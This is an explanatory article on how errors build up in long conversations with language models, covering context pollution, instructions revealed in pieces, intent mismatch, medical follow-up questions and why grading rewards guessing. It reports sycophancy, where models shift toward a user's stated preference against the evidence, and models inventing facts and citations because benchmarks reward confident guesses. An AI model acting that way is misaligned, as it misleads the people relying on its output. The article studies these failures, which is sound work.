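# Errors in long conversations with language models, and how much expert checking their output needs

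## How a chat session works and where errors can enter

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text as output. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let a person exchange messages with such a model. Professionals now use them for legal research, reviews of medical trials and similar work that used to take days of reading. A long chat can go wrong in ways that a single question cannot. The model can base its fiftieth reply on a wrong figure from its fifth, or follow an instruction from the first message less closely as the chat goes on, without anyone noticing. Researchers have measured many of these failures separately, and their results are relevant to deciding how much of the output an expert has to check before someone relies on it.

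### What the model receives at each turn

Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. The process then repeats with that token added to the text.

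A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is, so that the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the likelier token is about 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 times as probable at 0.5. The same chat can therefore produce different answers if run twice, and a difference of one word early in a reply, such as a date, can affect everything after it. Experimenters often set the temperature to 0 so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. Users of recent models may not have that option. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

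A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. Between turns the model usually keeps no memory of the chat. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the application has to send the full history of the conversation with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its text generation in the same way. If u stands for the user's messages and r for the replies, the input at turn t, in the notation of Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, is

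C_t = (u_1, r_1, …, r_{t−1}, u_t).

This record is the transcript. Both companies can also store it on their own servers, so the application sends only the new message. That saves some programming, but the old text still goes into the model with each new message, and OpenAI bills all of it as input every time.

The application usually puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from whoever runs the application, before the transcript. The model's input can also include documents the user pasted, or passages that software found by searching a collection and inserted because they seemed to match the question (retrieval-augmented generation).

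The history is only text in a request, so nothing guarantees that the model wrote the replies under its name. Anthropic lets programmers insert synthetic replies, and according to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, replies under the model's name are only presumed to come from it. Researchers use this to delete or rewrite an earlier reply, run the chat again and see what changes. Because the history is resent with each request, a sentence from the third reply in a 60-turn chat is part of the input for each of the 57 replies that follow, with no mark to show whether it was right.

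The context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for the company's newest chat models and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. When a chat nears or exceeds the window, the software may reject the request, drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces the transcript with a shorter summary or selection.

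### An invented case: the 200-claim memo

Analytical work is high-stakes when its reader acts on the result and cannot easily see how it was produced. A programmer can often find errors in a model's code by running it, but a minister who receives a ten-page memo sees neither the chat that produced it nor the documents used in that chat.

In this invented example, an analyst at a health ministry uses a model to write an evidence memo, which the minister will read before deciding whether the state should pay for a new screening test. The memo takes 60 turns to write and contains 200 atomic claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately, such as how many people a trial enrolled or what screening interval a guideline recommends. The analyst pastes in about 375 pages of trial reports, or 150,000 tokens, and each turn adds another 1,000 tokens on average. By the end, the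 chat contains about 210,000 tokens, which would overflow a context window of 200,000 tokens and fill about a fifth of a window of 1 million.

### Where errors enter

A reply depends on the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), the input, and random sampling. Sampling can turn a good answer into a bad one, but the content of most errors comes from the parameters or the input.

The analyst's request is part of the input, and it is incomplete. The analyst opens by asking for the evidence on the test, but doesn't mention until turn 12 that the programme would cover people over 60. Users commonly spread requests out like this. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that no single user message contained a majority of the conversation's distinct content words in 30.1% of the commercial conversations it examined and 48.7% of those from a public research collection. Word counts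 are a rough measure of what a request contains, and users never write down some of what matters. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to note their private thoughts while they chatted. One user asked for help preparing for a trip and was dissatisfied with the standard checklist they received because it overlooked the conference they were travelling for.

Where the documents have gaps, the model fills them from its parameters. Training fits those parameters to predict likely text, so the model may supply a trial result that looks plausible but isn't real.

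The model's earlier replies are also part of its input. If reply 9 mistakenly gives a trial 4,100 participants where the report gives 1,400, the transcript contains both numbers from turn 10 onwards. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses the term "context pollution" for cases where models rely too heavily on their own prior responses, so that errors cascade. A simple sign of this is an error that recurs in later replies. Using *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of questions on law, research, medicine and coding, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared in later ones.

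Errors can also enter as the transcript gets longer. At turn 2, the analyst asks the model to leave out trials without a published protocol. The request is still in the transcript at turn 45, but the model includes such a trial anyway. Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of its own product, warns in *Context windows* that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

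With the smaller window, compaction starts before the memo is finished and may drop the rule from turn 2. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that information discarded by compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps, even if the application stores the full record.

The analyst may also bias the model's replies. Mentioning at turn 40 that the minister favours the programme can be enough to make later replies more favourable to it. Agreeing with the user against the evidence is called sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested for it in conversations of five replies, using a language model as a judge to quote the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of the quoted sentences came from the first reply, and 31 to 33% came from the fifth. The judge picked the clearest sentence rather than the earliest, so the sycophancy may well begin sooner than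 these figures suggest. A test that stopped after one reply would still miss nearly all of the quoted sentences.

### Hallucinations and other errors

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as an ungrounded output, meaning one that neither the knowledge in the model's parameters nor the documents in the chat support. People often use the word more broadly, for any mistake a model makes. Nobody can look up exactly what a model absorbed in training, so the researchers instruct the model to cite a source for every factual claim and then check the source. For someone checking a memo, a hallucination is therefore a factual claim that neither a real source nor the material in the chat supports.

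Under this definition, a hallucination can be true. A model that guesses a trial's enrolment has hallucinated even if the number is correct. A claim can also be grounded but false, if it repeats a mistake in a published report.

A citation can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a content failure, the source exists but does not support the model's statement about it. Fan and colleagues give an example of a content failure, in which a model described SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Searching for the title exposes a reference failure in seconds, but someone has to read the source to find a content failure.

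Fan and colleagues separate hallucinations from reasoning errors and retrieval errors, since these reflect different abilities. Omissions need a category of their own. In the invented memo the kinds might look like this:

| Kind of error | Example in the invented memo |
|---|---|
| Reference failure | The memo cites a 2019 trial that nobody ran |
| Content failure | The trial is real, but it reports no fall in deaths and the memo claims one |
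| Reasoning error | Both costs are correct, and the memo subtracts them wrongly |
| Retrieval error | The search returns a guideline for a different disease, and the memo follows it |
| Omission | The largest trial, with an unfavourable result, does not appear |

Published error rates can miss the kind of error in the last row. For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues compute the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify. If 20 of the memo's 200 claims had no support, the rate would be 10%. The missing trial would not change the rate, because the formula counts only claims that the model made. A model could even lower its rate by writing less. Fan and colleagues guard against this by sampling up to five claims from each reply, which makes models easier to compare but does not detect omissions.

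### Three meanings of "long"

In studies of long conversations, "long" can mean that a chat has many turns, that it has many tokens, or that it involves a task whose facts change along the way. The invented memo is long in all three senses, and its facts change at turn 35, when a new price list alters the cost of each test. A finding about one kind of length may not hold for the others. Şenol lists three reasons from earlier research why accuracy might fall, which match the three senses fairly well: models anchor on their own earlier replies, miss information in the middle of a long input, and fail to keep track of a changing state.

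Most of the evidence comes from chats with far fewer than 60 turns. Fan and colleagues used three turns. Jin and colleagues collected 2,155 real conversations, with ten minutes for each task, and report a median of 8 "turns", compared with 2 in two older collections. They appear to count each message as a turn, which makes the medians four exchanges and one. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes the evidence on the effect of length in multi-turn conversations as scant. Şenol's dialogues of 100 turns are an exception. They also raise another problem, because questions may get harder as a chat goes on. Accuracy can then fall because of the harder questions rather than the length of the chat, unless the experimenter holds difficulty constant.

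Every turn adds tokens, so an experiment needs a control to separate the first two meanings. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) joined three successive programming requests into one long prompt. Models did somewhat worse on this prompt than on the original single request, but substantially better than when the same requests came over three turns. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages through conversation, reduced the number of tokens instead. When the input limit fell from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens, one of Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose from 42.0 to 47.8, still below the 76.1 it scored in a single turn.

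In the most direct control, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*) took finished conversations from five models, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. On a subset of 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 0.068. So the content of the old replies had done the harm, and their length had added almost nothing. Across all 2,973 conversations, the gain was smaller, at 0.027. The conversations were also short, so the result doesn't show what happens at 200,000 tokens.

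Changing facts are a separate problem, and many tests leave them out. In the experiments in *Found in Conversation* (2026), for instance, each new message adds information and never withdraws any. Şenol's dialogues include changes. For example, turn 7 might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 might ask how many the warehouse now holds.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied how eight models internally represent a detail of a request after the user changes it. These models process text from left to right, so later words cannot revise the internal representation of earlier ones. Simple classifiers could still recover the old value from the representation at the place where the user had first stated it, with 87 to 90% accuracy, and the new value from its own place with 89 to 94%. Guessing would give 50%. The old value also kept influencing the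 output. Dokme and Heck hid the place where a value was stated and measured how far the model's preference for that value dropped. The drop averaged 14.66 units of log-probability while the value was current and 6.31, a little under half as much, after the user had replaced it. In the invented memo, the old price of the test would still influence the model's output, along with the new price, when it writes the cost section.

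## Answering too early when a task is revealed in pieces

In the invented memo, the age group doesn't come up until turn 12. Until then, the model can ask about age, cover several age groups or assume one. Models usually make an assumption and answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance by giving models the same tasks in one message and in pieces.

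### How the experiment splits a task

The researchers took tasks from existing tests, where each task is one complete instruction with a set method for scoring the answer. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

A sharded conversation reveals an instruction like this over several turns. To prepare one, a language model cuts the instruction into segments that each contain one piece of information, then rewrites them as chat messages, called shards. The first shard gives the goal ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"), and the rest can come in any order. To check that the rewriting lost no information, the researchers joined the shards into one message and ran it ten times, then did the same with the shards shuffled.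 They kept an instruction only if both versions scored at least 80% as well as the original, and they reviewed every set of shards by hand.

In most of the tasks, another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has the whole instruction, and at each turn it picks the shard that best fits the exchange, rewords it lightly and sends it. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reply with the shard about melting. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and extracts any answer for scoring. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and the best answer counts. The tested model therefore gets several tries, compared with only one when it receives the whole instruction in a single message. The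 researchers inspected a sample of conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

In Jay's problem, the model could answer too early. After three messages it knows that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so it answers "three hours". When the user mentions the melting at turn 5, the model adjusts its old answer instead of working the problem out again.

The experiment compared three ways of giving the model a task. In the full condition, the model got the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it got all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, it got at most one shard per turn. The concatenated condition controls for the rewording, because a badly split instruction would lower the score there too.

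Laban and colleagues used six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task and ran each one ten times per condition on 15 models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This produced more than 200,000 conversations. None used more than 20,000 tokens, and most used fewer than 8,000, so the results provide little evidence about very long inputs.

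### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers report three numbers for each instruction. If S_1, …, S_N are the scores from N runs, each between 0 and 100, then

P = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

P is the model's average performance, A is its aptitude (how well it does in its better runs), and U is its unreliability. The researchers then average each number over all the instructions.

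Suppose a model scores 100 on a problem in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other. Its average is 90, and its aptitude, the 90th percentile, is 100. The usual method puts the 10th percentile of ten runs nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, so here it is 90. Unreliability, the gap between the two percentiles, is therefore 10. If the model solves the problem in only six runs, the average falls to 60 but aptitude stays at 100. The two lowest scores are now both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability is 100.

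The distinction matters because the same fall in the average can have different causes. A model averages 60 if it solves the same six problems out of ten on every run, but running it again would not help with the other four because it lacks the ability to solve them. The average is also 60 if the model solves each problem in six runs out of ten. It then has the ability, and another run may well succeed.

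Both measures are coarse when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Two failures in ten runs are enough to raise unreliability to 100, and a model that succeeds in only two of the ten still has an aptitude of 100.

### How much the scores fell

Every model tested scored lower on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces were joined into one message, the models scored 95.1% as well on average as they did with the original instruction, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss.

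Laban and colleagues report the size of the loss in two ways. Their introduction gives a fall from 90 points to 65, or 28% of the starting score. Their headline figure is an average drop of 39%. To calculate it, they divided each model's sharded score by its score with full instructions on each task, then averaged the ratios, which gave 61%. This method gives tasks with low scores as much weight as tasks with high scores. GPT-4.1's score for summaries fell 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, which counts as a drop of half. Its maths score fell 21 points, from 91.7 to 70.7, which counts as a drop of only 23%. The 90 can't be an average over all six tasks, because even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 78 on them with full instructions. It is closer to what the stronger models scored on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

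Most of the loss came from unreliability, the gap between a model's better and worse runs on the same instruction. Unreliability rose by 112% on average, while aptitude fell by 16%. In sharded conversations, the gap averaged about 50 points. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when they got everything in one message, but this advantage largely disappeared in sharded conversations. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than the others.

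The researchers also tested whether splitting instructions so finely caused the problem. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and regrouped the shards into anything from one message to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini it was 32, 45 and 56. Two turns were enough to cause much of the increase. Laban and colleagues conclude that how finely an instruction is split makes little difference, but GPT-4o's figures suggest that further splitting increased unreliability somewhat. These instructions were more complex than most, which may have made the drop in reliability at two turns unusually large.

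Splitting doesn't hurt every task. When the researchers had models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, scores did not fall. The models could leave their earlier translation intact as new sentences arrived, whereas a new fact about Jay's snowballs can change the whole answer. In the invented memo, summarising trials one by one resembles the translation task. Recommending whether to pay for the test is more like the snowball problem, because the recommendation depends on the age group, the price and the trial results.

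### Why models answer wrongly

Laban and colleagues identify four causes. Models attempt a full answer too early, rely too much on their own earlier attempts, neglect information from the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that introduce extra assumptions.

The evidence on early answering comes from the programming and maths tasks. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in their first reply, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared. Conversations in which the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The pattern held across nearly all the models, but it doesn't prove that waiting would have helped. Models may guess sooner on confusing problems. A correct answer also ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured position as a share of the turns that took place,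 a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth.

Correct programs were 27% longer when the task was revealed in pieces than when it was given in full, which suggests that parts of earlier attempts had stayed in them. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from turn 2. Conversations with the shortest replies scored an average of 40.7 points, compared with 35.6 for those with the longest.

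Models could avoid some bad assumptions by asking more questions. Laban and colleagues cite a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that people are 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. But telling a model that it may ask seems to help little. When Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification, its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

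### Repeating, restating and starting afresh

Lowering the temperature makes answers more reliable when one message contains the full instructions, but it helps less in sharded conversations, where the instructions are revealed over several messages. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Some randomness remains in practice at a temperature of 0, and its effects build up over several turns.

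The researchers also tried repeating the user's information. In one version, each new message repeated all the earlier shards. In another, called recap, the conversation ran as usual and then a final message restated everything. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
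| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn, then a recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new shard per turn, repeating earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, but it had an unfair advantage because the final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. A recap is also hard to time in practice, since users often don't know when the last detail has come up. Repeating the details at every turn is more realistic, and it recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

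A recap gives the model the same facts as a single message containing all the shards, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. The main difference is that the transcript still contains the model's earlier replies. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models did better after the researchers blanked out their earlier replies. Users can remove the replies by opening a new chat.

Laban and colleagues therefore recommend that when a chat goes badly, users start a new one and put all their requirements in the first message. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new chat. They did not test this with users, and the best evidence for it is the high score for concatenated shards. Those shards came from a verified instruction, whereas a summary by a model that has already gone wrong may include its wrong assumptions. The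 analyst should check such a summary against the original messages. For the memo, the new request would state the age group, the current price and the rule about trial protocols together.

### Newer models and users who change course

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report in The Decoder. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39% was measured against full instructions, while the report describes a comparison between sharded and concatenated instructions. Measured against concatenated instructions, the original loss would have been roughly 36%.

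According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that losses in real use could be worse, because the simulated users were so simple. The Decoder also reports that users who change their minds would probably cause steeper drops. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) tested this with simulated users who can reveal a new detail, revise an old one or switch to a related task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. Each conversation ends with an existing test question, and the researchers worked backwards from it to invent the earlier turns, so the original scoring method still applies to the last answer.

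GPT-5.5's scores show how much each kind of change matters. Each kind occurred twice in a conversation, and the last row combines all three:

| What changed during the chat | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one full message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
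| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising a detail did little harm, although The Decoder had predicted steeper drops when users change their minds. Switching tasks did much more harm in maths and database queries. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because the search and database tests had only 100 questions each and the software test had 50. The small samples may explain why GPT-5.5 did worse at search when users only revealed details than when they also revised them and switched tasks.

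GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower in maths when it received the details gradually. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on problems from the same collection. The newer test held back fewer details, which explains some of the improvement. Even so, a loss of 39% is probably too high an estimate for strong recent models on simple tasks of this kind.

Other models did worse, though not always because they misunderstood the user. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair when the request evolved. GPT-5.1 often used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files, before finishing the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on the same task.

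### When the model also searches for documents

Professional users often combine a chat with document search, and splitting the request can harm the search as well as the answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) adapted the sharding method to 750 questions that require facts from several documents. They tested ten models with seven search methods and without search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

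On average, scores fell by 11.7% when the search software received all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it received only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. This matches the original finding that most of the loss comes from inconsistency.

Part of the loss came from the search. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, found 45.6% of the supporting passages when it searched with the original question, but only 18.6% when it searched with the same information reworded as chat messages. Searching again at each turn recovered some of the missed passages. Even in pairs of conversations where the search found all the supporting passages both times, the answers scored 11.6 points lower when the question came in pieces.

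Restating the whole question at the end could restore the full score with search methods that first use a language model to extract names or keywords from the question. This step makes them less sensitive to the question's wording. With the other methods, restating the question restored only part of the lost score.

The size of the loss varied widely between models. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, so the loss is not inevitable, but its answers became less consistent, with unreliability nearly doubling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions and lost 5.4 points. These experiments tested no newer OpenAI model, so they don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 lose.

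### The dispute over what the loss means

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but dispute the explanation. Training rewards models for being helpful, so when a request is incomplete, a model guesses what a typical user would want and answers that. In their view this is a reasonable strategy, and it fails when the actual user wants something else. They separate the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two parts, summed over the possible intentions I of the user:

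P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

Liu and colleagues distinguish how well the model infers what the user wants, P(I | C), from how well it carries out a request it has understood, P(R | I). They argue that only the inference gets worse in a long conversation.

To test this, they had a separate model, the mediator, read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request, which a fresh assistant then answered. They gave the mediator rules that another model had written by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages. One rule was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. GPT-5.2 averaged above 90 when it received the instructions all at once and 48.5 when it received them in pieces. The mediator raised the lower score to 72.6, and two other models gained 20 and 21 points with it. A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised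 GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

These results, like the modest fall in aptitude, suggest that the models could still do the tasks. They don't show that the way users express themselves causes the losses. Liu and colleagues argue that the conversation may lack information the model needs, and that larger models or better training alone cannot fix this. In the sharded test, however, the transcript contains all the information by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same shards in one message. Gemma-4-31B's small loss is also evidence that large losses aren't inevitable for every model.

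Tack and colleagues tested the split between understanding and execution more directly. They asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had revealed two details, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. Part of the loss therefore comes from misjudging what the user wants. But when they gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the user's intention at every turn, its score on database queries after task switches rose only from 65 to 75, short of the 80 it scored with a single message. With only 100 questions, the 5-point gap could be chance. But scores stayed below 80 in the other scenarios too, which suggests that earlier turns interfere even when the model is told what the user wants.

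Researchers also disagree about whether sharding resembles real conversation. Liu and colleagues object that revealing facts in random order creates artificial confusion, for instance when a user modifies something before defining it. Laban and colleagues say their simulated user chose shards to fit the conversation. But order seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues put the shards in a logical sequence, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6, compared with 50.4 in the original experiment on the same four kinds of task.

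A more serious weakness is that the simulated user rarely corrected the model's mistakes, whereas someone who knows that snowballs melt would probably object on seeing "three hours". Laban and colleagues concede that their conversations are not representative and describe the experiment as a stress test. They still think it understates real losses, because their user always states the goal at the start, eventually reveals every detail and never gives up. The scoring also counts the best of several attempts. Both arguments are plausible, and a simulation can't settle whether the passive user inflates the losses more than these other features reduce them.

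### Real patients' follow-up questions

For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 real exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients, and tested five models on 238 of them. The models received the patient's questions in order and saw their own earlier replies. GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100, giving 50 to answers that were relevant but lacked something important, such as a safety warning.

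All five models did worse by the third question. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 72.3 to 47.3. Llama 3.3 70B fell the least, by 7 points. This resembles the loss in the sharded experiment, but the task there stays the same, whereas a patient's third question may be harder than the first.

Munnangi and Savage tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the models' earlier replies with the physicians'. If the models' own mistakes were causing the decline, better replies should have helped. Claude Haiku improved by 3.6 points on the third question, but GPT-5 fell by a further 9 points, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconclusive. The researchers conclude that harder questions explain most of the decline. They attribute 156% of GPT-5's decline to difficulty, a figure above 100% because the model did worse with the physicians'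 replies than with its own.

That figure shows the limits of the method, because better replies should not have lowered the score if difficulty were the only thing left after the replacement. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the model may have imitated the physicians' brevity and left out points that counted toward the score. The replacement also leaves the patient's information spread over several messages, which is what the sharded experiment was designed to test. A closer comparison would put everything the patient had said and the third question into one message.

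The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the sharded result. It does show that a decline over a real conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. The study also found that GPT-5's next answer was completely wrong 38.6% of the time after a completely wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one. Mistakes may carry over from one reply to the next, but the gap may also arise because some patients' cases are harder from start to finish.

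GPT-5 gave at least one fully correct answer and one completely wrong one in 16.8% of the exchanges, and Claude Haiku did so in 27.7%. Whatever caused this inconsistency, a patient who had checked one answer and found it correct would have had little reason to trust the others.

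## Invented facts and sources

A model guesses what the user wants when a request is incomplete, and it also guesses at facts it doesn't know. These guesses can read exactly like facts it has learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

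Their explanation has two parts. The first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and the way developers grade models afterwards rewards guessing.

### Facts without a pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur throughout the collection. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the collection doesn't contain someone's birthday, the model can only complete the sentence "She was born on" with a plausible date.

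Kalai and colleagues turn this into a formal result by comparing the writing of statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model can do the easier task too, because it assigns every statement a probability. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones, and say that the model accepts a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|E|. Now take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and let m be the share that the model misclassifies. The rate at which the model writes false statements then satisfies

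error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. For a birthday, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the training text never gives the date, the model cannot tell the right one from the others. In that case m can approach one half, and the error rate can approach 100%.

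To estimate how many facts are like this, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear so often in the text. The enrolment of the small trial in the invented memo is more like a birthday, because perhaps only one report mentions it.

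The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem. But the proof applies only to models that imitate their training text. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and later stages of training could teach a model to reply that way when it is unsure.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Those later stages do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that they don't remove it because most tests treat models as exams treat students. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays even when p is 1%. If a wrong answer cost L points, guessing would earn

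p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers use scores on such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

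Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers are each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
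|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test question so that a model can adjust to it. When they told GPT-5 how they would score errors and abstentions, its score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. An analyst who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can expect fewer guesses, but the remaining answers won't be 90% reliable.

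### Is grading really the cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives would change the style of a language model's guesses without removing the cause of its invented facts. They attribute the problem to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer learns which words tend to occur together and continues the pattern. Where the training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something coherent, and in their view it cannot detect that it lacks facts. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments.

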